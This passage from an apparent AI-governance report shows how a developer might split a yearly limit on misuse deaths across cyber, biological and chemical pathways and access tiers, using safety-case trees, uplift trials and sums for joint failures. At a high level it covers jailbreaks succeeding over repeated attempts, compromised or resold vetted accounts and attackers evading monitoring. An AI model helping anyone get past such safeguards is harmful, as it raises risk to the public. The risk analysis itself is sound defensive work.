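Each vetted account uses 0.0001 deaths of the limit, 500 times as much as a public account, which uses 0.0000002. This is because an attacker with a vetted account is 10 times as likely to succeed as one with a public account, and a vetted account is 50 times as likely to be in an attacker's hands. Although vetted users have passed a check, their accounts are worth stealing or applying for under a false name, whereas most public users have no interest in breaking into computers.

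These figures also limit how far the vetted programme can grow. If one account in 20,000 is malicious or compromised, a programme with 40,000 accounts adds 4 deaths a year instead of 2. To offset the increase, the developer would have to halve the rate of bad accounts, halve the attackers' chance of success, or take an allowance of 2 deaths a year from elsewhere. Taking it from public users would mean closing the public service. By comparison, another 20,000 public accounts would add only 0.004 deaths a year.

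The developer can't estimate the groups in isolation, because attackers move between them. If the developer expels the one malicious vetted user and that person opens a public account, they still add 0.2 deaths, so the total falls by 1.8 rather than 2. Better public safeguards can also raise the total. Suppose new classifiers halve the success rate of public attackers, and one of the ten responds by getting a vetted account. The nine who remain add 0.9 deaths and the two vetted attackers add 4, so the total rises from 4 to 4.9.

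This division gives no share to internal use, which assumes that no employee will misuse the model or lose control of an account. Suppose an attacker gains access to a staff account once every 20 years and, with no refusals to work around, has a 10% chance of success each time. At 80 deaths per success, that adds an average of 0.4 deaths a year, and the developer would have to reduce the other groups' shares by that amount.

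The figure for theft counts all of a stolen copy's future harm in the year of the theft. It also depends heavily on the security team's estimate of the yearly chance of theft. If that estimate were 5% instead of 1%, theft would use up the whole cyber share. The 100 deaths cover only cyberattacks, but the same thief could get help with a biological weapon, so the biological share needs its own entry for theft, based on the same yearly chance.

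### Resold and compromised accounts

The estimate for vetted users depends on a single bad account among 20,000, so small changes matter.

| What happens | Vetted access | Cyber total |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious or compromised account, as planned | 2 | 5 |
| Attackers take over one more account | 4 | 7 |
| Three attackers share the one compromised account | 6 | 9 |
| A customer resells access to 1,000 people, one of whom is malicious | 4 | 7 |
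| A customer resells access to 1,000 people who resemble ordinary public users | 2.002 | 5.002 |

Resale to ordinary people adds almost nothing, because only about one public user in a million is malicious. But people who buy vetted access from a reseller have usually failed or avoided the developer's checks, so they are unlikely to be ordinary. The developer's records would show 20,000 accounts in every row of the table, so the developer should also count the people using those accounts, as far as it can.

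If a second bad account is likely, the developer can return to its limit by restoring enough refusals to cut the success rate of vetted attackers from 2.5% to 1.25%. Those refusals would also make the programme less useful to the 19,998 legitimate customers.

Spot checks can't establish that only one account in 20,000 is malicious. If the developer thoroughly investigated 1,000 random accounts and found nothing, the programme could still contain nearly 60 malicious accounts (at 95% confidence), which would mean nearly 120 deaths a year. The developer needs to monitor every vetted account, and the monitoring has to catch people who know what it is designed to detect.

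### Estimates of exposure for cyberattacks

An exposure factor is the expected harm under one kind of access divided by the expected harm under public access. In the hypothetical developer's division, vetted access has a factor of 1 and theft has a factor of 0.5. Anterola and colleagues estimated such factors for cyberattacks, and the harm they apply to.

They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year without AI. They divided this among ten pathways and five tiers of attackers, from unskilled criminals to states. For each pathway, they guessed how many extra attacks a highly capable model would lead to, how many of those would succeed and what each success would cost. For password theft by phishing, for example, they began with 80 million attempts a year and added 20%. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the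 added damage is $19.2 billion.

Under public access, the added harm across all ten pathways totals $67.9 billion a year. The calculation is for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Low-skill attacks, those by the two lowest tiers of attackers, account for 73% of the total. These attacks are phishing, ready-made malware, email fraud and ransomware against small companies.

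The method counts only extra attacks, so it leaves out any harm from the model making existing attackers more effective. If the people behind the original 80 million phishing attempts used the model to raise their success rate from the assumed 10% to 12%, that pathway alone would add another $16 billion in harm.

The total also depends little on how capable the model is. For the middle tier of attackers, which includes the gangs that hold large companies to ransom, Anterola and colleagues assume a 60% success rate, based on a test in which Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model that never completed the test would still add $49.9 billion a year by their method, because the test doesn't affect the figures for low-skill attacks. They also estimate the middle tier's success rate by multiplying the success rates of the steps in an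 attack, which gives 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

They then multiplied each tier's harm by an exposure factor for each kind of access. The table shows the factors for three of the five tiers and the total for all five.

| Kind of access | Least skilled attackers | Middle tier | States | Added harm a year |
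|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Weight theft has no separate row. Anterola and colleagues treat it as negligible by including it in the small remaining risk from internal use, whereas the invented developer gives it a fifth of the cyber share.

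Vetting changes both the amount of harm and who causes it. The middle tier's share of the harm rises from about a quarter under public access to about half under vetted access, because skilled gangs are better at passing the checks. A developer that runs a vetted programme should therefore worry less about clumsy fraudsters and more about criminals who can set up a convincing front company.

Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with $1 billion a year, a rough reference taken from SB 53's single-incident figure. Reducing $67.9 billion to $1 billion requires cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Safety filters alone leave exposure at 58% of that level, but vetted access meets the target by reducing it to just under 0.5%.

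That verdict is fragile, as the paper acknowledges. The exposure factors are guesses, with no measurements behind them. The estimate of $500 billion has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other figure changes with it. At the low end, exposure could be as high as 7.4% of the public level, and at the high end it would have to be below 0.74%. The paper also sets the figures for the ten pathways so that they add up to $500 billion, which makes the dominance of low-skill attacks an assumption rather than a finding. Public access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range, while vetted access reaches $0.63 billion at the top of it. The paper calls for independent audits of identity checks, monitoring, jailbreaks, compromised accounts and weight security before anyone relies on the result.

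One assumption about vetted access deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Each exposure factor is

access × usable ability × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage.

Anterola and colleagues assume that 1% of the least skilled attackers and nearly all state attackers get vetted access. Their factors for those two tiers are 0.001 and 0.09, so an attacker who gets in can do at most about a tenth of the harm they could do through the public service. The invented developer instead assumes that an attacker with a vetted account is ten times as dangerous, because vetted users face fewer refusals. If attackers in the paper's model could do as much harm with vetted access as with public access, the $0.32 billion would rise to about $3.2 billion, and vetted access would fail too.

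The authors also set the benefits to defenders at zero. If defenders' AI tools cancelled half the harm from low-skill attacks, the public total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. Public access would fail either way. A developer with a limit on gross harm should count defensive benefits that make AI-assisted attacks less likely to succeed, such as a company's AI filter blocking an AI-assisted phishing email. Blocking an email that a criminal would have sent anyway is a separate benefit, which the limit doesn't include.

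Anterola and colleagues propose requiring all companies to add extra safeguards for any model that completes the simulated network attack within 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They don't use the dollar figures to set this threshold. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 trials and a 92% chance in 50, so the main protection against a lucky result is their further requirement to fix the number of trials in advance.

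### How companies restrict cyber access

OpenAI's vetted cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue for defensive work such as analysing malware and Red for authorised attacks such as penetration tests. The table combines the programme's current rules, from OpenAI's help pages, with test results from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The test measured how often a model completes advanced cyber requests, such as getting around a login.

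| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Anyone | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Advanced cyber requests completed in August 2026 | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

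On these requests, a Blue user's access is much closer to the public's than to a Red user's. A developer that treats all vetted users as one group could badly misjudge the risk they add. Suppose that 18,000 of the invented developer's vetted accounts have the public success rate of 0.25%, the other 2,000 have 2.5%, and the rate of bad accounts is the same in both groups. Vetted access then adds 0.38 deaths a year rather than 2, and the 2,000 accounts contribute more than half of it. The success rates can't be taken from completion rates, because a model that answers 60 times as many advanced requests doesn't make an attacker 60 times as likely to succeed.

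OpenAI has moved cautiously with its Astra model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that the model had critical cyber capabilities. It planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. By late November, only Red customers had access to Astra with fewer refusals, and OpenAI was still working on extending this to Blue. OpenAI thus offers Astra with two levels of safeguards, plus a stricter level that refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

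Astra's standard safeguards are also stronger than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the proportion that got through fell by about four-fifths. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once.

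Many of Daybreak's rules address compromised and resold accounts. Individuals must verify their identity and use a physical security key, which makes an account harder to hijack. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations go through a business check, and Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins in one place. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber from a customer's own software must by default come from approved internet addresses. The reduced safeguards apply only to people or projects for which an administrator has turned them on. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or pass outsiders' requests through their accounts.

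The group with access is growing. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised cyber tools, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. OpenAI also lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own security products and services, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This may be good for defence, but it makes the number of vetted accounts a poorer measure of how many people the models reach. If small utilities lose control of accounts more often than security companies do, adding them will also increase how much of the limit the average vetted account uses.

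Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that required this. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with GPT-5.5, which did worse than Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack but reached OpenAI's High threshold, so OpenAI added safeguards and a trusted-access programme. A restriction that a company adopts voluntarily can be just as effective as one its policy requires, but outsiders have less reason to expect it next time.

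No developer appears to publish estimates of risk by user group. OpenAI's completion rates by tier help with one part of the calculation, but its pages on Daybreak and Astra don't give the number of malicious or compromised accounts, the probability that an attacker succeeds or the expected harm. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for the size of the programme only as "thousands" of security professionals. A developer could publish the number of accounts in each tier, how many it had banned for misuse and how many had been hijacked, without revealing its detection methods to attackers.

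### The dispute over open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer rely on its own safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch off external filters, train the model to stop refusing, and share the altered copy, and the developer can neither see nor stop this. Zhang argues that decisions made before release therefore matter more for published weights than for any other kind of access.

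Underestimating a model's risk also does more harm when its weights are open. Suppose a developer estimates that a model will add 2 deaths a year, but it actually adds 10. If the model runs on a public service and the developer fixes the problem after three months, there will be 2 more deaths than estimated. If the weights are open and remain useful to attackers for five years, there will be 40 more.

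Supporters of open release argue that it spreads power more widely and lets far more people find and fix security flaws. Defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems and run it on their own computers, which matters to a hospital or utility that can't send sensitive data to an AI company. They also don't need anyone's permission to use it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models across the industry often refuse defenders' legitimate requests. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed.

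That complaint is a better argument for loosening the rules for vetted defenders than for releasing more weights, since the attackers' advantage comes from weights that are already open. Closed models can also help defenders a lot. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to prepare patches for 948 potential flaws in Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and that the whole search cost $1.2 million. But OpenAI decides which software to search and who qualifies for access, and a defender it turns away has no comparable alternative.

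Zhang doubts that collective defence will be enough. AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust with critical systems, and defenders have to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one working flaw. That comparison is a little unfair to defenders, since one patch to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it. But many organisations take months to install patches, and attackers can use a newly released model immediately. An early poll of experts suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

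Withholding a model's weights may only delay attackers' access to its capabilities. Zhang cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models lag behind the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag persists, attackers will soon have an open model as capable as any that a company withholds. Still, defenders with access to the closed model can use it in the meantime to find flaws and patch them. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

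The invented developer can decide whether to release its weights openly using figures it already has. Without safeguards, its system would add 30 deaths a year through cyberattacks, six times the cyber share, and another 70 through biological and chemical attacks. These figures rule out open release. Had the developer instead applied the exposure factor of 2 from Anterola and colleagues to the 2 deaths from its public service, it would have expected only 4 deaths from cyberattacks. It might then have concluded that open release fitted within the share of 5. The borrowed factor is too low here because it compares open weights with a public service that has weaker safeguards than this developer's. The factor grows as a company protects its public service better, even though the open weights are no more dangerous. For this developer, it is at least 15.

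A developer could publish a weaker model's weights if the model's risk without any safeguards were within every pathway's share by a wide margin. Theft would then no longer matter, because anyone could download a copy. The developer would need the margin because people may later find ways to make the same weights more capable, and by then it would be too late to withdraw them.

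## Showing in the safety case that the shares hold together

The hypothetical developer has given biological attacks a share of 3 deaths a year, cyberattacks 5 and chemical attacks 1, and has kept 1 in reserve. These figures add up to 10, but they are only a plan. In its safety case, the developer has to show that the system stays within each share and that nothing outside the shares pushes the total over the limit.

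### From one pathway to several

Clymer and colleagues set out their example safety case as a tree, in which narrower claims support broader ones and evidence supports the narrowest. The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above a threshold. Three other claims support it. C1 is that only one pathway matters. C2 is that the risk on that pathway stays below the threshold if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards remain in place and keep working.

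The paper words C1 in two ways, and the difference matters once several pathways carry risk. In the summary, C1 is that the assistant can't add to the risk at all except by helping novices along the one pathway. If that is true, C0 follows. In the full version, C1 is that no other pathway can take the risk above the threshold, but the pathways could still exceed it together. Suppose the threshold is 10, the main pathway adds 9 and another adds 4. Each is below the threshold, but the total is 13.

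C3 also has to change. It rests partly on a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The invented developer can't claim this, because it estimates a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the weights and has set aside a fifth of its cyber share for the consequences.

A tree for several pathways could look like this:

- Misuse of the system adds no more than 10 expected deaths a year.
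  - The parts add up to no more than 10, in the same unit and against the same baseline, and each death counts once.
  - The list of pathways is complete apart from the reserve, so unlisted pathways add no more than 1.
  - Each listed pathway stays within its share.
    - Biological attacks add no more than 3.
    - Cyberattacks add no more than 5: 2 through public access, 2 through vetted access and 1 through stolen weights.
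    - Chemical attacks add no more than 1.
  - Failures that weaken several pathways at once also fit within the limit.
  - All of this stays true until the next review, because the developer notices changes and corrects them in time.

Each listed pathway now needs its own version of C2, with its own test requests and red team, and with the pathway's share of the risk limit in place of the threshold. A pathway may need more than one version, since the original C2 covers only novices.

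The completeness claim is the hardest to support, because nobody can test a pathway that isn't on the list. For risks with many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the developer tests the safeguards on tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest of the category, which gives some reason to think the safeguards also cover unlisted routes. The tests don't show how many deaths those routes would cause if the safeguards failed, so the developer still needs the reserve.

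### Turning the biological share into a test

No laboratory can measure 3 deaths a year, so the developer has to convert the share into a quantity closer to what an experiment can measure. Under the running example's assumptions of 20 biological attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, 3 added deaths a year correspond to 0.003 added successes a year, or 0.00015 per attempt. The average chance of success can therefore rise from 0.1% to at most 0.115%.

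This assumes the number of attempts stays the same. If the system attracted three more attempts a year without making any of them more likely to succeed, those three would use up the whole share.

Experiments usually measure a ratio, such as how many times likelier people are to succeed with AI than without it. The largest ratio that fits within the share is

1 + share ÷ expected deaths without the system = 1 + 3/20 = 1.15.

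The answer depends heavily on the baseline, which is a guess. With a baseline of 2 deaths a year, the system could make success 2.5 times as likely, but with a baseline of 60, it could make success only 5% more likely.

Even a perfect experiment could hardly detect a change from 0.1% to 0.115%. If the system made no difference, the developer would need about 550,000 people in each group, all attempting the attack, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large at 95% confidence. Nobody could run such a study, so researchers measure success at harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of an attack.

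### What a trial with 153 novices found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

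Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three-quarters. Far fewer people finished than the team had expected, so the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

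There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.)

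If a whole biological attack had the same uplift as a typical task, the invented developer's unsafeguarded system would add about 8 deaths a year at the central estimate and 32 at the top of the interval. It would prevent about 5 at the bottom. The share of 3 deaths a year falls well inside that range, so the trial can't show whether the system would stay within that share.

A larger trial would help, but it would be expensive. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, ruling out a ratio of 1.15 would take about 9,000 people per group. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million. At the same average cost per person, the larger trial would cost over $220 million, though some costs wouldn't grow with the number of participants. Easier tasks need far fewer people. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells,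 and a task like that would need about 500 people per group. But easier tasks are less informative about the steps that stop most attackers.

### From laboratory tasks to attacks

An attack requires more than success at a laboratory task, and small gains can multiply across its steps. If AI made each of four steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about four times as likely to succeed, which is the increase the running example assumes for the unsafeguarded system. Yet the statistical model put the uplift for finishing the three core tasks at only 1.32, so gains don't necessarily compound this way. The trial also left out much of what an attacker must do. Participants received a working laboratory and the materials, and they completed separate tasks rather than one continuous project.

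Forecasters expect outbreak risk to rise less than proportionally with laboratory skill. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. In a follow-up survey, respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled the median forecast, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

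A limit on expected deaths applies to the absolute increase, which can be large even when the risk only doubles. If the extra outbreaks were all attacks and each killed 100,000 people, they would add 400 expected deaths a year, forty times the invented developer's limit for all misuse.

The survey is also evidence of how far a safety case can rely on expert judgement, which supports several claims in Clymer's tree. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%. These errors were on the cautious side, but a safety case can't assume that future errors will be too.

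Other evidence suggests that the trial could understate what current models can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their tasks were all on a computer, so the result doesn't cover hands-on work, but it suggests that AI helps a lot with knowledge and planning.

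In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one of the core tasks, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing suitable materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to try an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Poor advice, as well as poor laboratory technique, had therefore held many participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. This is a reason for concern, but the reanalysis doesn't measure the additional uplift, because it can't show how the other participants would have done with better advice.

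Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial's result as a worst case. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform novices' abilities, but not as evidence that a newer system stays within a share of 3.

### Why biology still lacks a number

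In July 2026, after trying to apply their cyber-risk method to biology, Anterola and colleagues similarly concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. Cybercrime analysts can compare their estimates with breach reports and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how many deaths follow. Experts can estimate all three and give ranges, but there is no record to check those estimates against.

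Anterola and colleagues also looked for a test that covers a whole attack, still has room for models to improve and has support from independent groups, but found none. Anthropic's own trials with biology experts came closest. They measured an uplift of 1.82 for one model and 1.97 for a later one, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the differences could be noise.

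The paper sketches a threshold to use once better evidence exists. It would be met if simulations put the uplift in attack success above a factor such as 2 at the 90th percentile, with the gains at stages where physical obstacles and lack of hands-on skill now stop people. A threshold of 2 would be far too loose for the invented developer, because doubling the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 20 deaths a year, nearly seven times the biological share.

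The developer can make more progress by testing its safeguards. Without them, the system adds 60 deaths a year, so the safeguards have to prevent 95% of those deaths. In Clymer's model, safeguards work by delaying attackers, so of every 20 novices who would persist long enough to succeed without safeguards, at most one can persist long enough to succeed with them. A red team can measure the delay, but not how long real attackers persist or whether the unsafeguarded figure is 60 or 180. At 180, a 95% cut would leave 9 deaths a year instead of 3.

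The developer should therefore list these inputs as assumptions and give the value of each at which the claim fails. With a 95% cut, the claim fails if the unsafeguarded figure is above 60. If the developer could show a 98% cut, the claim would hold for figures up to 150. A margin like this is more useful than a more precise estimate of success per attempt.

### When one failure opens every pathway

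The biological, cyber and chemical pathways rely on many of the same refusals, classifiers, identity checks and monitoring systems, so one fault can raise the risk on all of them. The expected deaths from each pathway can still be added together, but only if each estimate includes the risk of a shared failure. Each team may test its own safeguards, find that they work and leave the shared failure for somebody else to count.

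Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a failure that returns every listed pathway to its unsafeguarded risk, a total of 100 deaths a year. If the teams' estimates add up to 9 but leave this failure out, and the failure would last a full year, the expected total including the reserve is

0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 100 + 1 = 14.55.

If the developer closes the gap within a month, the failure adds only a twelfth as much:

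9 + 0.05 × (100 − 9)/12 + 1 = 10.38.

Even that is over the limit, so the developer has to reduce the shares. If S is their new total, it needs

S + 0.05 × (100 − S)/12 + 1 = 10,

which gives about 8.6. The remaining 0.4 becomes a separate entry for joint failures. At the same proportions as before, the shares become 2.87 for biological attacks, 4.79 for cyberattacks and 0.96 for chemical attacks.

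| How long the failure lasts | Expected total if the shares stay at 9 | Listed shares that keep the total at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10.01 | 8.99 |
| One week | 10.09 | 8.91 |
| One month | 10.38 | 8.62 |
| Three months | 11.14 | 7.85 |
| One year | 14.55 | 4.21 |

If the developer needed a year rather than a month to respond, it would have to halve the shares, and its safeguards would have to be about twice as good on every pathway.

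The 5% matters just as much, because it means one general failure every 20 years, which is optimistic for safeguards that many people are trying to defeat. If one happened every two years, the listed shares would have to fall to about 5 even with a one-month response. The calculation also leaves the reserve untouched, although a general failure would probably open unlisted pathways too. If those pathways would add 9 deaths a year without safeguards, a 5% chance of a month-long failure adds another 0.03 expected deaths a year.

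Theft of the weights is a joint failure that the developer can't eliminate. If the yearly chance of theft is 1%, every 100 deaths that a stolen copy could lead to through biology use up one expected death per year of the biological share. The safety case should state the chance of theft once, and both the cyber and biology teams should use that figure.

Dependence between safeguards can also weaken the protection on a single pathway. If refusal training and a classifier each miss 1% of dangerous requests, only one in 10,000 gets past both, provided their failures are independent. But if a tenth of the requests that defeat the training also defeat the classifier, the figure is one in 1,000. Teams should test safeguards together as well as separately.

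In their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues add up ten pathways as if they were separate, though they acknowledge that they aren't. For instance, stolen passwords can lead to ransomware, and a compromised supplier can lead to extortion of its customers. They recommend replacing the sum with an attack tree, a diagram that follows each route to its final outcome. The analyst multiplies the harm from each final outcome by its probability given everything that led to it, and adds the results. The tree would prevent double counting and show the invented developer which causes its pathways share.

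### How quickly the developer must respond

Clymer and colleagues built a simulation to find out how long a developer can safely take to respond when safeguards fail. Novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment the safeguards fail completely, and everyone partway through an attempt starts to progress as fast as they would with an unsafeguarded model. Averaged over many runs, the risk climbs gradually, because a novice needs time to turn answers into an attack. With their example inputs, the risk took about three months to cross the threshold.

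The paper's safety case gives the developer one month to correct a dangerous deployment, well within those three months. The paper calls the one-month figure arbitrary, a placeholder for however long a company would need. It also combines the rule with a forecast, so the developer acts when it expects the risk to exceed the threshold rather than after it does.

A developer with several pathways can't simply adopt the three months, because the simulation covers only one pathway, on which attacks take a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a failure let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such risks as an open question. Some cyberattacks may well pose risks of this kind. The response time should depend on the fastest pathway that a shared failure opens, even if the slower ones account for most of the deaths.

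The three months also depend on the gap between the starting risk and the threshold. A developer that has divided its whole limit and uses every share in full has no gap. Even with a gap, the time can be short. If the listed risk started at 6 and rose steadily to 100 over a year, it would pass 9 in less than two weeks.

Attackers keep the answers they received while the safeguards were down, so much of the harm from biological attacks could come months after the safeguards are fixed. The calculation behind the figure of 10.38 leaves out this later harm because it assumes that the added risk ends when the failure does. But it also assumes that the risk jumps to 100 on the first day, which is too pessimistic for a slow pathway. The two errors partly cancel, but a developer would need its own simulation to find out by how much.

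### Adding up uncertain estimates

Each team will have a range of risk estimates for its pathway. A cautious developer might add together the upper bounds of these ranges, where each bound is a figure the developer is 95% confident the true risk doesn't exceed. If the best estimates for three pathways are 2, 3.5 and 0.5 deaths a year, and the upper bounds are 3, 5 and 1, the bounds add up to 9.

If the errors are independent, 9 is too high for the 95% bound on the total. All three estimates would have to be badly low at once, and it is more likely that some will be low while others are high. For errors that follow a bell curve, the distances from the best estimates to the bounds combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

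6 + √(1² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = 7.9.

A developer can use this result to argue that it has 1.1 deaths a year to spare only if the errors have no common cause. The teams may have hired the same red team, consulted the same experts or made the same assumption about how long attackers persist. If that assumption is wrong, all three estimates are too low, and the bound on the total is the full 9 deaths a year. If the teams calculated their bounds on the assumption that the safeguards work, a general safeguard failure raises the risk to 100, far above all of those bounds.

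Even when errors are independent, adding upper bounds can understate the total if the errors are rare and large. Suppose each of three pathways has a 4% chance of containing a hidden flaw that adds 50 deaths a year. Each team's 95% bound leaves the flaw out, because 4% is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one pathway has the flaw is 11.5%, so a 95% bound on the total has to include it. Averages would have included the flaw, since a 4% chance of 50 deaths a year adds 2 deaths a year to each pathway's expected harm.

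The best approach is to simulate the total directly. Each run should first draw the factors the pathways share, such as the attackers' skill and whether there is a general failure of the safeguards, and then those specific to each pathway. The average of the runs can be compared with the limit of 10, and the worst runs show how high the total could be in a bad year. Anterola and colleagues haven't yet done this for their cyber estimates, which use single figures throughout and leave the ranges for later work.

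Doubts about the claims in the tree accumulate too. If the top claim needs ten others to be true and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. Some claims can be false without the total risk exceeding the limit, because other pathways may carry less risk than their shares allow. But a reviewer should ask how confident the developer is in the top claim, as well as in each claim below it.

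### Who may change the shares, and when

A team should be free to move allowance within its own pathway, for example from public to vetted access, if it records the change and the pathway's total stays the same. Someone who doesn't stand to gain should decide on moves between pathways. The cyber team wants a larger share so that it can refuse fewer requests, as do the managers responsible for the product's revenue. A risk officer who reports to the board would be a better choice, with an outside reviewer who sees every transfer. The risk officer should also control the reserve.

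The risk officer should be especially reluctant to take allowance from biology, because a low estimate is weak evidence of spare allowance when nobody can measure the risk well. Suppose the biology team estimates its risk at 2, below its original share of 3, and the developer gives the spare 1 to cyber. If the true biological risk turns out to be twice the estimate, the total is 12, whereas it would have been 11 without the transfer.

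The developer should recalculate the shares whenever something they depend on changes. A more capable model or a new tool can raise the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds, and a larger vetted programme can raise the number of bad accounts. A new pathway uses up part of the reserve. If a shared failure that the developer expected once in 20 years happens in the first year, the developer should raise its estimate of how often that failure occurs.

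Reviews at fixed intervals are also necessary, because some changes are too gradual to set off an alarm. METR proposes large laboratory trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests companies run on each model. Four new frontier models came out during Hong's trial, so the biological evidence will usually cover older systems than the one in the safety case. METR accepts a delay of some months only where a company can reverse a release or tighten its safeguards afterwards, and where the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that publishes a model's weights can do neither, so it would need the evidence before publishing them.

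If a forecast shows a pathway exceeding its share within the response time, the developer should strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before that happens. It can start with the access that carries the most risk per user. Closing the vetted cyber programme, for instance, would remove about 1.8 deaths a year and affect 20,000 accounts, compared with 10 million on the public service. Clymer and colleagues suggest rehearsing the response before release, which would also show whether the developer can act within a month.

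If a pathway has already exceeded its share, the claim about that pathway is false, even if the total is still below 10. The developer shouldn't then raise that share by taking allowance from another pathway, because a share that can be raised whenever the risk exceeds it doesn't limit the risk. Instead, the developer should bring the risk back down, find out why the forecast was too low and check whether the same error affects the other estimates. The safety case shouldn't count as valid again until an outside reviewer has accepted the revised version.

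If the overall limit is breached, the developer should restrict access at once. Before release, a general failure had a 5% chance of happening and added only 0.38 to the expected total. Once one has lasted a month, it has added about 7.6 expected deaths and brought the year's total to 17.6. To bring that year back to 10, the developer would have to eliminate all the system's added risk for about nine months. Few companies would do this voluntarily, so the developer should state in the safety case, before release, whether its limit applies to each year as it turns out or only to the forecast.

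## How a total limit can be met while a few groups bear the harm

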